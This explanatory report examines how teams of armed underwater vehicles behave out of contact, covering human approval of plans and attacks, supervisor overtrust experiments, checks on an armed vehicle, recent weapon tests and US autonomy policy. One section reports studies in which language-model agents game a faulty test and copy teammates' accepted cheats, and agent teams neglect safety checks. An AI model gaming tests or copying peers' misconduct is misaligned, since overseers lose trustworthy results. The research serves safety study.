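| 20 minutes | 36 | 10 minutes | 1.5 km | 7 km² |

The original search square is 100 km². With one call every 12 hours, the submarine could usually be anywhere in an area almost a hundred times that size by the time the answer comes. Calling every 20 minutes keeps the submarine close, but a vehicle has to surface 36 times in a mission that depends on staying hidden.

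The answer can also be out of date when it arrives. The person approves an attack on the contact as it was when the report was sent, so the approval should include a time limit and a limit on how far the contact may have moved. For example, if D receives permission to fire within ten minutes at a contact within 1 km of its reported position, but finds it 2 km away, D has to ask again.

How much a lost opportunity matters depends on the mission. If the team is there to find out whether submarines use these waters, it succeeds even if it reports at hour 12 that one passed through at hour 9. But if the submarine is on its way to attack a convoy, people may die because the team let it go. The mission planner can weigh this before launch, and might let the team break silence only to request permission to fire.

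That request would come when D is close to the submarine and the submarine is most likely to hear it. If the planners won't let D or a teammate take that risk, they have decided before anyone hears a contact whether D will hold its fire or shoot without asking.

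## What do experiments with human supervisors and with teams of AI agents show?

Human approval works as a safeguard only if the supervisor can spot a bad plan and is willing to refuse it. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly with simulated drones and simple computer tasks. The supervisors in these experiments nearly always had a live link to the vehicles, so the results apply more directly to approving individual actions during a mission than to approving a plan before launch.

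### Approving plans from a bidding team

The 2011 experiment in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* is the most like the four-vehicle example. Cummings, How and colleagues put one person in charge of four simulated vehicles: two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles divided their tasks with the consensus-based bundle algorithm, the auction that Choi and colleagues designed for teams without a leader. The person chose which tasks to include in the plan, and the vehicles worked out which of them would do each one. The person also had to approve every new plan, decide whether each contact was hostile, and approve each missile launch.

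After about half an hour of training, each participant ran three ten-minute missions. A button flashed and a sound played whenever the software had a better plan. This happened every 30, 45 or 120 seconds depending on the mission, or up to about 20 times per mission. The participant could accept the plan, try adding other tasks to it, or keep the old one.

The 31 participants were told to review the plans when prompted, but only nine did so. The rest ignored the prompts some or most of the time. The nine changed about 30% of the plans. Cummings and colleagues compared them with an operator who accepted every plan, usually within half a second. Teams supervised by the nine found up to 50% more targets and, at the two faster rates, searched up to 30% more of the area. Human changes made no measurable difference to how well the team tracked targets or how many hostile ones it destroyed.

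This is good evidence that a person can improve a search plan, but the 50% figure is probably too high. Cummings and colleagues selected the nine after the experiment, partly because they had outperformed the others. The always-accepting operator also never suggested new places to search, so some of the gain may have come from suggesting places rather than correcting plans. The experiment also can't show how often a supervisor would have caught a bad plan, because nobody planted any among the good ones.

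*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined how participants responded to the prompts. Frequent replanning could overload people and make the whole team perform worse. Participants who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own increased their workload and made the vehicles perform worse. People who played video games cooperated more with the software. The nine cooperative participants had no military experience, which is a problem for a navy that would choose its supervisors from its officers.

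In this system, once the person had marked a contact as hostile, the armed aircraft shadowed it until the launch order came. The person still had to approve the launch, but the weapon was already in position by then. In the hour 9 auction, D moves even earlier, before anyone has identified the contact.

The simulated vehicles could plan ten tasks by auction in under a second. The same auction could take half an hour over the Utah fleet's acoustic link, so a person supervising an underwater team might be asked to approve a plan while the vehicles were still revising it.

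### Good advice and bad advice

A series of experiments at the University of Western Australia included deliberate errors in a program's recommendations. In each mission, the program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the participant accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. The program sometimes overlooked one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

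In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds to decide in each. A program gave them advice, which was wrong in a quarter of the missions. In half the missions, the screen also showed how the program had arrived at its advice, including any condition it had missed. This explanation made participants faster and more likely to accept good advice, but no better at rejecting bad advice, even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen.

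The earlier *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found the same pattern. Participants accepted 94% of good advice with a fuller explanation and 88% with a shorter one, but rejected bad advice about equally often with either. Suppose an officer reviewing 100 plans, 20 of them bad, accepts good plans at these rates and catches half of the bad ones with either explanation. The officer would approve about 75 good plans with the fuller explanation and 70 with the shorter one, along with 10 bad plans in both cases.

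Some obvious remedies have been disappointing:

- Stating the program's confidence: the 2024 experiment told half the participants whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. When confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.
- Explaining only on request: Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose when to see the fuller explanation. They chose it in 41% of missions, and no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their accuracy didn't improve either.
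- Withholding the recommendation: in an experiment with 142 students, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that people were better at noticing faulty information when the program didn't recommend a vehicle. But they chose the vehicle more slowly and less accurately.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. The fuller explanation helped at both speeds, but it didn't offset the effect of the shorter time limit.

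This favours plan approval, since an officer can study a plan for hours before launch but may have only minutes to answer a request to fire. But more time may not remove the tendency to agree, which also appeared in the 25-second experiment. No participant in these studies had hours to examine a single decision.

### Giving up a correct answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* gives some reason to doubt that an approver is safer if they form their own view before seeing the machine's. In a simulation of drone warfare, people had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty. They made a first choice, heard unreliable advice from a robot, and then made a final choice.

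Participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. Guessing between the two possible answers would also give roughly 50%. The two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, the Houston Herald reported. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. In later interviews and surveys, participants indicated they had taken the decisions seriously. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

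These people could not check the advice, and nobody told them whether their final choices were right. A trained sonar analyst would have more basis for judging it, but an officer who receives a 30-byte message amounting to "submarine, request permission to fire" is in a similar position, because the officer has the machine's conclusion but very little of the evidence.

### One person and a hundred vehicles

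Recent work with larger swarms has focused on the supervisor's workload. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that one supervisor's estimated workload was normal 95% of the time, and that the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how carefully the supervisor reviewed decisions, since someone who accepts everything may not be busy either.

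The effort also seems to come in bursts. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, worked with a swarm whose planning relied on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Physical measurements showed little strain while the plan worked, but more when part of it failed and the volunteer had to go back to the language model for another plan. In an underwater team, a person is least likely to be available at these difficult moments, so the vehicles are left to check their own work.

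### Nine agents and a check that nobody made

Two studies from November 2026 examined how well AI agents check one another's work. The agents were language models that could write and run programs, exchange messages and share files.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

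Compared with single agents, the teams tended to save money but miss more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The gaps were smaller on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview's was the smallest. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent or from the same team's record on another job.

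Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem than each would do alone. To measure it, they had another language model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Statistically, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis job but only 16% in the news job, where the effect was too weak to be conclusive. The researchers only observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

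They then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team across all five models, in points on a 100-point safety score.

| Arrangement | Sepsis job | News job |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
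| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The specification was a document the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable arrangement, though it didn't fully close the gap in the news job. The lead alone worked very well in the first job but had almost no effect in the second. The chat's average combines very different results, since it helped Mythos Preview a great deal in the sepsis job and didn't help Opus 4.6 at all.

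Peer review among the agents didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety and requiring them to report concerns to the manager didn't reliably help either. The first of these measures spread the duty across all eight programmers, and the second left it to a manager who relied on their reports. The safety lead differed because the duty belonged to one named programmer, who could also fix any part of the program.

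All five models came from one company, Anthropic, and bidding algorithms work quite differently from them. Vehicle C checks the team's combined behaviour only if someone has programmed it to, whether or not D is there. But the result can be similar, because no vehicle in the hour 9 auction checks whether a weapon should be moving toward an unidentified contact.

A team could have one vehicle, say A, check all the assignments against the mission limits and stop any that break them. The agents in the experiment shared files and stayed in communication, but A might be out of range when D wins the task. D would then need a rule to stay away from contacts until A agrees, treating silence as a refusal. The specification alone had only a modest effect on the AI agents, but they were free to interpret it, whereas D's software can reject a task that breaks a written limit.

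### Cheating that passes between peers

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents respond to a teammate's misconduct. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified, and not to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

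Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated.

Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the acceptance label acts as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works.

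Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No work was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. In small teams, warnings worked much better when the cheating work had no label, with 20% of agents cheating after a warning, than when the system had marked it as accepted, with 82% cheating.

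The effect had exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem. Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all used programming problems.

A vehicle that only compares bids can't learn from a teammate that a boundary is negotiable, because bids are numbers and the vehicle's rules stay fixed. The opinion-based method of Thota and colleagues can make vehicles copy one another's choice of site, but it can't make them abandon a limit in their software. Vaid's results would matter much more for a team that planned with language models. If B left the square and its report was marked "accepted" because the format was valid, C might treat that as permission to leave too. Such a team should check each report against the mission limits before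 marking it as accepted, and any warning would have to reach C before C acted on the report.

### An experiment with underwater teams

None of these experiments tested whether a person could approve a plan, lose contact for hours, and get the behaviour they expected. In a proper test, officers who might really sign such missions would review plans for the four vehicles, some containing a planted flaw, such as a lock joining "close and classify" to an attack. The researchers would count the flawed plans the officers signed and the sound ones they refused. An officer could sign a sound plan without understanding it, so the researchers could also ask each one to predict where D would go if B heard a contact at hour 9.

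The researchers would then cut the link and run the same missions with leader-follower, hierarchical and peer-to-peer teams, using the same vehicles and message losses. For each team, they would record how often D approached a contact without permission, a split team sent two vehicles after the same contact, and the team lost a contact it should have followed. Some runs should include a vehicle that breaks a limit, to see whether the others notice it, stop it or follow it. Once the link was restored, the officers would decide whether to approve an attack, some from a 30-byte report and others from a full one, with different amounts of time to answer.

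This would take far more runs than most sea trials allow. The researchers would need about 150 judgements of flawed plans under each condition to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in the share caught, and more if the same officers made many of the judgements. Rare failures in the water are even harder to measure. If a team goes wrong in 2% of missions, as Sotzing's did with its faulty predictor, there is a two-thirds chance that a trial of 20 missions will have no failures. Being 95% sure that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 missions without a failure. At 12 hours per mission, that is 150 days of continuous running.

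Most of the runs would therefore have to be simulations, with fewer at sea to check that the simulated link fails realistically. The simulation should include silences as long as those Schneider and Schmidt observed off Florida, because dropping single messages at random would make every kind of team look better connected than it is.

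## What happens when a team out of contact turns toward an engagement?

A team can go from searching to being close to attacking through a series of minor-looking changes. In the hour 9 auction, for example, D, the only armed vehicle, won the task of classifying a contact 2 km outside the square. The approval covers only searching, classifying and tracking inside the square. D's software also contains an attack task, because the navy may want to order an attack at a later call, but nobody has given permission to use it.

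Suppose the contact is moving away at 2 knots, slowly enough for the vehicles to follow. By hour 12, when the team next calls shore, it will be about 13 km outside the square.

### From classifying to firing

D's first move exceeds the approval, because D has to leave the square to reach the contact. Software can easily detect this if it has the square's boundary. The move also sends a weapon toward something nobody has identified, which breaks no rule unless the planners wrote down a limit on D's approach.

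D listens and labels the contact a submarine. The next task, tracking, is on the approved list, so software that checks only the task's name will accept it even though D is outside the approved area.

When the contact grows fainter, D moves closer to hear it better. For D's software, this is still the same task. But a good position for following a submarine may also be a good position for attacking it. A submarine crew that noticed D couldn't tell whether it was tracking them or preparing to fire, and might act as if it were preparing to fire.

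At some point the contact also becomes a target, which may only take changing one entry in D's records from "unknown" to "submarine" to "hostile". The person asked the team to find out what the contact is, and "submarine" answers that. "Hostile" is a judgement about whose submarine it is and what it is doing there, which an approval to classify doesn't clearly cover. Making the contact a target means deciding to attack it, and this team has no authority to do that. But if the attack task starts whenever the entry reads "hostile", setting the entry to "hostile" amounts to deciding to attack, whatever the designers meant by the word.

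Firing is the only step that looks serious by itself. By then D is in position, has a labelled contact, and needs only permission to fire.

Software can miss the progression if it compares each change only with the step before it. Suppose a rule lets a vehicle shift its task by up to 1 km without asking. Ten shifts can each pass this check and leave D 10 km from where it started. A limit such as "stay within 3 km of the contact" has a similar flaw because it moves with the contact. Each vehicle should therefore carry the approval as the person signed it, in a form that no vehicle can edit, and compare every change with that original.

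### The sequence with plan approval

If A leads the team, B reports the contact and A decides how to respond. A's software may treat the boundary as a fixed limit, so A saves the report for shore and the sequence ends. Or it may only deduct a few points for any task outside the square. A valuable enough contact then outweighs the deduction, and A sends D. Little then prevents A from ordering vehicles to track and follow the contact. An advantage of this arrangement is that one vehicle makes the first decision, so engineers have only one piece of software to inspect and one record to read afterwards.

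In the hierarchical team, A directs B and C, and C directs D. A orders C to have the contact identified, and C sends D because D is closer. A is allowed to choose which part of the team takes a job, and C to choose which vehicle does it. A's order doesn't mention a weapon, and C's order may not mention the boundary if A passed down only the task and a position. Each order looks acceptable, but together they send an armed vehicle out of the square. To prevent this, A would have to include the mission limits with every task, and C would have to apply them again when choosing a vehicle.

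A team of peers needs no order to turn toward an engagement. After D wins the first auction, it is closer to the contact than any other vehicle, so it will probably win the tracking task and any later task too. The first auction may be a close contest, but the later ones hardly are, so a ban on D bidding has to apply from the first one.

All three teams should stop before firing, because the plan doesn't include an attack. Whether they do depends on how their software interprets the plan's task list. An attack is forbidden if the list covers everything the team may do, but if it covers only what the team must do, an attack may be open to any vehicle whose software finds a reason for it. The person signing the plan could easily assume that unlisted tasks are forbidden when the engineers built the software to treat the list as a minimum.

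A wider plan creates a less obvious problem. Suppose the person had also approved an attack on any submarine inside the square that matches a list of sounds. At hour 10 the contact turns round, with D still following, and enters the square at about hour 11.5. D's permission to attack now seems to apply, but D is in position only because it spent more than two hours outside its limits.

The breach is a reason to doubt the rest of the plan, even though the person accepted an attack on such a submarine in that place, because it shows that the team has been behaving in a way the person didn't expect. It would be safer if an armed vehicle that left its mission limits lost its permission to attack until a person restored it. However, one navigation error could then leave D without that permission for the rest of the mission.

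### The sequence with act approval

Suppose a person must approve the launch itself. D can still leave the square, follow the contact and take position before the team asks for approval. Cummings and colleagues' simulated armed aircraft did much the same when it shadowed hostile contacts while waiting for the launch order. The officer on shore must then either fire or probably lose the submarine, and may not learn from the request that D was never supposed to be there.

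C can surface to ask the officer while D keeps tracking. The team's structure determines what the officer receives and what happens to the answer.

In a team with a leader, A writes the request and receives the answer. If A fails before passing the answer on, D should hold its fire. If B has replaced A, B may receive an approval meant for A and have to decide whether it still applies. An approval to fire is safer if it names D and the contact, whichever vehicle relays it. The leader could then still lose the approval, but couldn't transfer it to another vehicle.

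In a hierarchical team, a report can lose its uncertainty as it passes up to the officer. D reports "probably a submarine", C shortens this to "submarine", and A asks for permission to attack a submarine, so the officer sees a more confident identification than D made. Relaying the messages adds only seconds, which matters much less than losing the word "probably". Sending the officer D's estimate unchanged would solve most of the problem.

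Peers may ask for approval to attack the same submarine more than once. If C and B both surface and report slightly different positions, the officer may think there are two submarines and approve two attacks. Or the officer may refuse C's request, and B, not having received the refusal, may ask again an hour later and get approval from another officer who is now on watch. Someone on shore therefore has to record each refusal against the contact, and no later request should succeed until someone with the authority to review it has done so.

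A navy could also require approval for an earlier step, such as D leaving the square or going within 5 km of a contact. The officer would then get the question before D had moved. Asking takes about 17 minutes, including the ascent and the ten minutes assumed earlier for a decision, and this slow contact travels only 1 km in that time. B can keep listening in the meantime. The delay would matter much more with a faster submarine, but the officer can refuse more easily at this point because the team has not yet put a weapon beside the contact.

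### Who changed the task

| Step | Who or what changes the task | Human decision it rests on | Where it could have been stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contact becomes a job | A as leader, A at the top of the hierarchy, or B by offering it to its peers | Which vehicles may create tasks | A rule that every new task must lie inside the square |
| D goes to classify it | A's order, C's order, or D's winning bid | Whether the boundary is a limit or a cost, and whether D may approach contacts | A boundary check in D, or a ban on D taking the task |
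| D tracks it | A's order, C's order, or another winning bid | The approval of tracking, which a person gave for the square | A check on place and vehicle as well as the task's name |
| D moves closer and takes position | D's own tracking software, in all three teams | The distance that engineers chose for good tracking | A minimum distance for armed vehicles |
| The contact becomes a target | Whichever vehicle enters "hostile" | The list of sounds, and what the label sets off | Keeping the label separate from permission to attack |
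| D fires | D's attack software, after an order, a bid or a linked task | Permission to attack, which the original plan doesn't contain | A lock in D that needs a person's permission |

In every team, D's own software moves it closer to the contact, so a leader that checks only the tasks it assigns won't detect the move. Different people also make the human decisions. An engineer may have chosen the tracking distance a year before a planner drew the square, and the officer who signed the mission may not have known that the distance and the square would interact.

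### A check in the leader

A leader has the best information about the assignments, so it can detect dangerous combinations that no single vehicle would flag. If A has information that the contact is outside the square and that D is armed, it can refuse to send D. Engineers also need to test this check in only one vehicle, though every possible successor needs the same software.

The check fails when A's information is old or incomplete. D may have left the square since its last report, and A can't object to a movement that D hasn't reported. The check also fails if A stops responding, unless D treats silence as a refusal. A fault in A affects the whole team, because followers that obey every order will also obey a wrong one. A leader therefore works better as an early check than as the only check.

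### Agreement among several vehicles

Another approach is to let D proceed only if several vehicles agree, for example if two out of three label the contact an enemy submarine. This helps a great deal if the vehicles make different mistakes. But vehicles with the same software, trained on the same recordings, will often make the same mistakes, and a deception like the one in the hospital-ship case could fool them all.

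The earlier misidentification figures show how much this matters. Each vehicle recognises 95% of enemy submarines and mistakes 2% of other contacts for enemy submarines, in waters where 1 contact in 100 is an enemy submarine.

| Rule for accepting the label | Accepted labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| One vehicle decides | About 2 in 3 |
| Two of three agree, with unrelated mistakes | About 1 in 10 |
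| Two of three agree, with half their mistakes in common | About 1 in 2 |
| Two of three agree, with all their mistakes in common | About 2 in 3 |

A planner who assumed the vehicles' mistakes were unrelated would expect one label in ten to be wrong. If the vehicles shared half their mistakes, the actual error rate would be five times as high. Mixing sonars and software across the team would reduce errors more than adding vehicles of the same kind.

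Peers can also mistake one report for several. Suppose B labels the contact an enemy submarine and sends that label to A and D. A hasn't detected the contact, so it copies B's label into its own records and sends them to D. D has now received the label from two vehicles, although only one of them detected the contact.

Counting the same report twice can greatly increase D's confidence. Before any report, the odds that a contact is an enemy submarine are 1 to 99. An enemy submarine gets this label 95% of the time and another contact gets it 2% of the time, so a report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. After B's report the odds are 47.5 to 99, a probability of 32%. If D counts A's copy as a second, independent report, it multiplies by 47.5 again and gets about 2,256 to 99, a probability of 96%, even though the copy adds no new information.

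Engineers who combine data from networks of sensors call this problem "data incest". One remedy is to attach the original source to every report. For four vehicles that takes four bits, each marking whether one vehicle has listened for itself, so even a Utah packet might have room. Another is covariance intersection, a cautious method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997 for merging position estimates when it isn't known how much information they share. It avoids false confidence, but when the estimates are independent, the merged result is less certain than it should be.

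The vehicles may all correctly agree that the contact is an enemy submarine, but their vote can't authorize an attack if none of them has permission to make one. Voting also requires enough vehicles to be within range and to communicate at a time when the team may want to stay silent. If D lowers the number of votes it needs whenever a teammate is missing, the vote is weakest as a check when the team is split.

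### A check in each armed vehicle

A check in D is closest to the weapon and doesn't depend on any message. D can compare its own position with the boundary, read its clock, count its attacks and reject an order from A that breaks a limit. This would stop several of the changes in the table, whichever kind of team D belongs to.

This still depends on D knowing its position. Satellite navigation doesn't work under water, so a vehicle has to estimate its position from its own movement. If the error grows by 1% of the distance travelled, D's estimate will be off by about 500 m after nine hours at 1.5 metres per second. D should stop well short of the boundary, or get a position fix before it relies on being inside.

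The harder problem is a label that D can't check. If B's message contains only "enemy submarine" and a position, D can confirm that the message came from B, but not that B was right. The sound that B heard would take far too long to send over a slow acoustic link. D could listen to the contact itself, but it would have to move closer, which would bring the attack nearer. Sending unarmed C to check avoids this, provided that C's sonar or software differs enough from B's to catch a mistake.

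D's check also can't control what the other vehicles do. B and C could leave the square, follow the contact and pass D a continuous track without D breaking any limit. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual robots' rules produce a group's behaviour, so correct rules in every vehicle don't guarantee that the team will behave correctly.

That is a good reason to put the final power to refuse in the armed vehicle, D, where engineers have to prove much less. They have to show that D can't fire without a valid permission from a person, whatever its teammates send, but they don't have to predict everything four vehicles might do together. A and the others can add their own refusals, but no leader's order or number of votes should let D fire without that permission.

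This makes it easy for the team to miss a real target, because one faulty vehicle, or an enemy imitating one, could keep refusing. The lock controls only the launch, so planners who want to keep D away from contacts also need a separate limit on its approach.

### A Chinese test from 2010

One underwater vehicle has reportedly gone from detecting a target to firing on it by itself. In July 2021 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a 2010 test by Chinese researchers, apparently in the Taiwan Strait. Researchers at Harbin Engineering University had just published the details. According to the newspaper, the vehicle received no instructions during the run as it followed a preset route, detected a dummy submarine, identified and located it, and hit it with an unarmed torpedo.

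If the newspaper's account is accurate, it was possible to automate the steps of the attack long before the current interest in armed underwater vehicles. The account is much weaker evidence that the vehicle could choose a target safely. The researchers supplied the dummy and set the route, so they had effectively chosen the target before the vehicle found it. A better test of target selection would have included fishing boats, whales and friendly submarines, and the account doesn't establish how the vehicle would have handled them. It is also unclear what permission steps the software contained or whether anyone could have stopped the attack.

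The test involved a single vehicle, although the researchers expected later vehicles to work in groups. A vehicle working alone detects the contact, labels it and fires, but a team can divide these steps among machines that can't check one another.

### CODE and Golden Horde

The better-documented tests with teams used aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), which aimed to let one person supervise a group of uncrewed aircraft while an enemy was jamming their communications. The aircraft were meant to find, track, identify and engage targets together under that person's command.

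In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, announced in 2019, DARPA used real aircraft together with simulated ones, initially supervised by a mission commander. When the testers degraded or cut communications, the aircraft continued toward the mission's objectives without live human direction, dividing up tasks and reacting to unexpected threats.

The aircraft in DARPA's test were in a position close to that of the four vehicles at hour 9, except that they could use radio among themselves, which a submerged team can't. The test shows that a team can keep working on its mission after losing contact with its supervisor. DARPA counted that as a success, and its announcement concentrated on how well the aircraft carried on. For an armed team, a useful test would also measure whether the vehicles stopped when the mission led somewhere their supervisor hadn't approved.

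The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme went further in that its vehicles were bombs. In December 2020 an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs that could exchange messages in flight. They detected a GPS jammer, applied rules of engagement that people had loaded beforehand, and determined that it was not the most important target. They then worked together to identify two higher-priority targets.

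The bombs didn't hit either one. They had calculated their new tasks, but a mistake in loading the software kept the instructions from reaching their navigation systems, so both flew to a backup location that people had chosen in advance. The backup worked because it needed no agreement between the bombs and no message from outside. D could have a similar backup, though a vehicle, unlike a falling bomb, has the better option of withdrawing.

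In a May 2021 test, a ground station sent a new target while six bombs were in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory stressed that the bombs selected only from set "plays", could not break the rules of engagement, and would not use artificial intelligence to decide independently what to strike. A play is a form of plan approval, since people choose the possible responses and the weapons select among them.

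Golden Horde is an encouraging example of narrow permissions, but its bombs flew for only minutes after a pilot released them. Their plays therefore had little time to go out of date, an advantage the four vehicles lack.

### The Excalibur launch

The most recent underwater case shows very little about authority. On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy's Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine, fired a US Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. According to Allison, the British government called it the first launch of a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel by either Britain or the United States. The test used an exercise torpedo and aimed to prove that the weapon and the vehicle worked together mechanically, electrically and in software. Barrett (2026), in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*, describes the result as still only a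 proof of concept.

How the launch was commanded remains unclear. Excalibur carried a "specialist management system to fire and control" the torpedo, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*. That describes the equipment that carried out the order, but not who gave it. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes the weapon, the vehicle and the partnership behind the test, but doesn't explain the launch order either.

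At least three arrangements would fit these facts:

- A person sent the order over a live link. This would be act approval.
- A person approved a launch at a set time and place, and the vehicle carried it out. This would be plan approval for a single, fully specified act.
- The vehicle fired when its software judged that certain conditions had been met. The person would then have approved the conditions and left the final judgement to the vehicle.

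All three could be safe on a test range with an exercise torpedo, but they would lead to very different behaviour if Excalibur met an unexpected submarine while out of contact.

An earlier trial makes the first arrangement plausible. In August 2025 the Royal Navy controlled Excalibur in British waters from a centre in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from the vehicle's home port, according to Naval Today's *UK’s first uncrewed submarine delivered* (2026). Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* reports that the vehicle was submerged at the time. Radio barely travels through seawater, so the connection probably went through an antenna, buoy or boat at the surface. The trial shows that distant control was possible in some conditions, but it took place more than a year before the launch and doesn't establish how the torpedo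 was fired.

Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, points out that Ukraine had already used armed uncrewed underwater vehicles, called Sub Sea Baby, against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea before the Scottish test. The Scottish test was new in that a British vehicle launched an American torpedo, only seven months after the US Navy approved the project.

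The next phase, Project Cutlass, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL. According to Naval Today, the project's subjects will include command and control and how navies might use such vehicles in practice. So the two navies showed that an uncrewed submarine could launch the torpedo before taking up, in a separate project, how people would command a submarine armed with it.

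## What do weapons policy and the law of naval warfare require of a team?

Most of the rules that would govern an armed underwater team concern a single weapon or a single ship. American policy classifies weapons by who picks the target, while a French ethics committee classified them by who sets the mission. The naval treaties are older, and their drafters had crewed ships, mines and torpedoes in mind. None of these rules clearly bans a team from acting on a plan that a human has approved, but they differ a good deal in what the plan may leave to the machines.

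### Who selects the target

American policy is in Directive 3000.09, which binds only the US military. The first version was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Its replacement is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both describe two kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
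- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still, by itself, find, track and identify potential targets, choose when to fire, and home in on the target. At hour 9, D could leave the square, classify the contact, follow it for three hours and take up a firing position without becoming an autonomous weapon. The important step is selecting the contact as a target, which the 2023 text defines as identifying it "for engagement". Entering "hostile" in D's records therefore counts as selection if the entry starts an attack, but using the same word in a report to shore does not.

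The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most need a senior review. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into service. Among other things, they check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, which gives a designer a reason to keep D semi-autonomous.

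Neither version requires a person to approve each attack. Approving the plan can therefore satisfy the directive, even for an autonomous weapon, if the system has passed its review and the commander uses it as the reviewers approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version defines an appropriate level of judgment or specifies who determines it.

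It is hard to tell how reviewers would treat an underwater team. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. In 2023 an official declined to comment on whether any had.

### The clause about lost communications

One rule in the 2012 directive closely fits underwater vehicles. Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target or target group that an authorized person had not already selected. If a person named a submarine before launch, D could attack it at hour 9 without asking again, but it could not choose a different submarine just because nobody was answering.

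The 2023 text drops this clause. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If a designer deliberately builds a mode that picks targets when the link fails, the weapon needs a review under either version.

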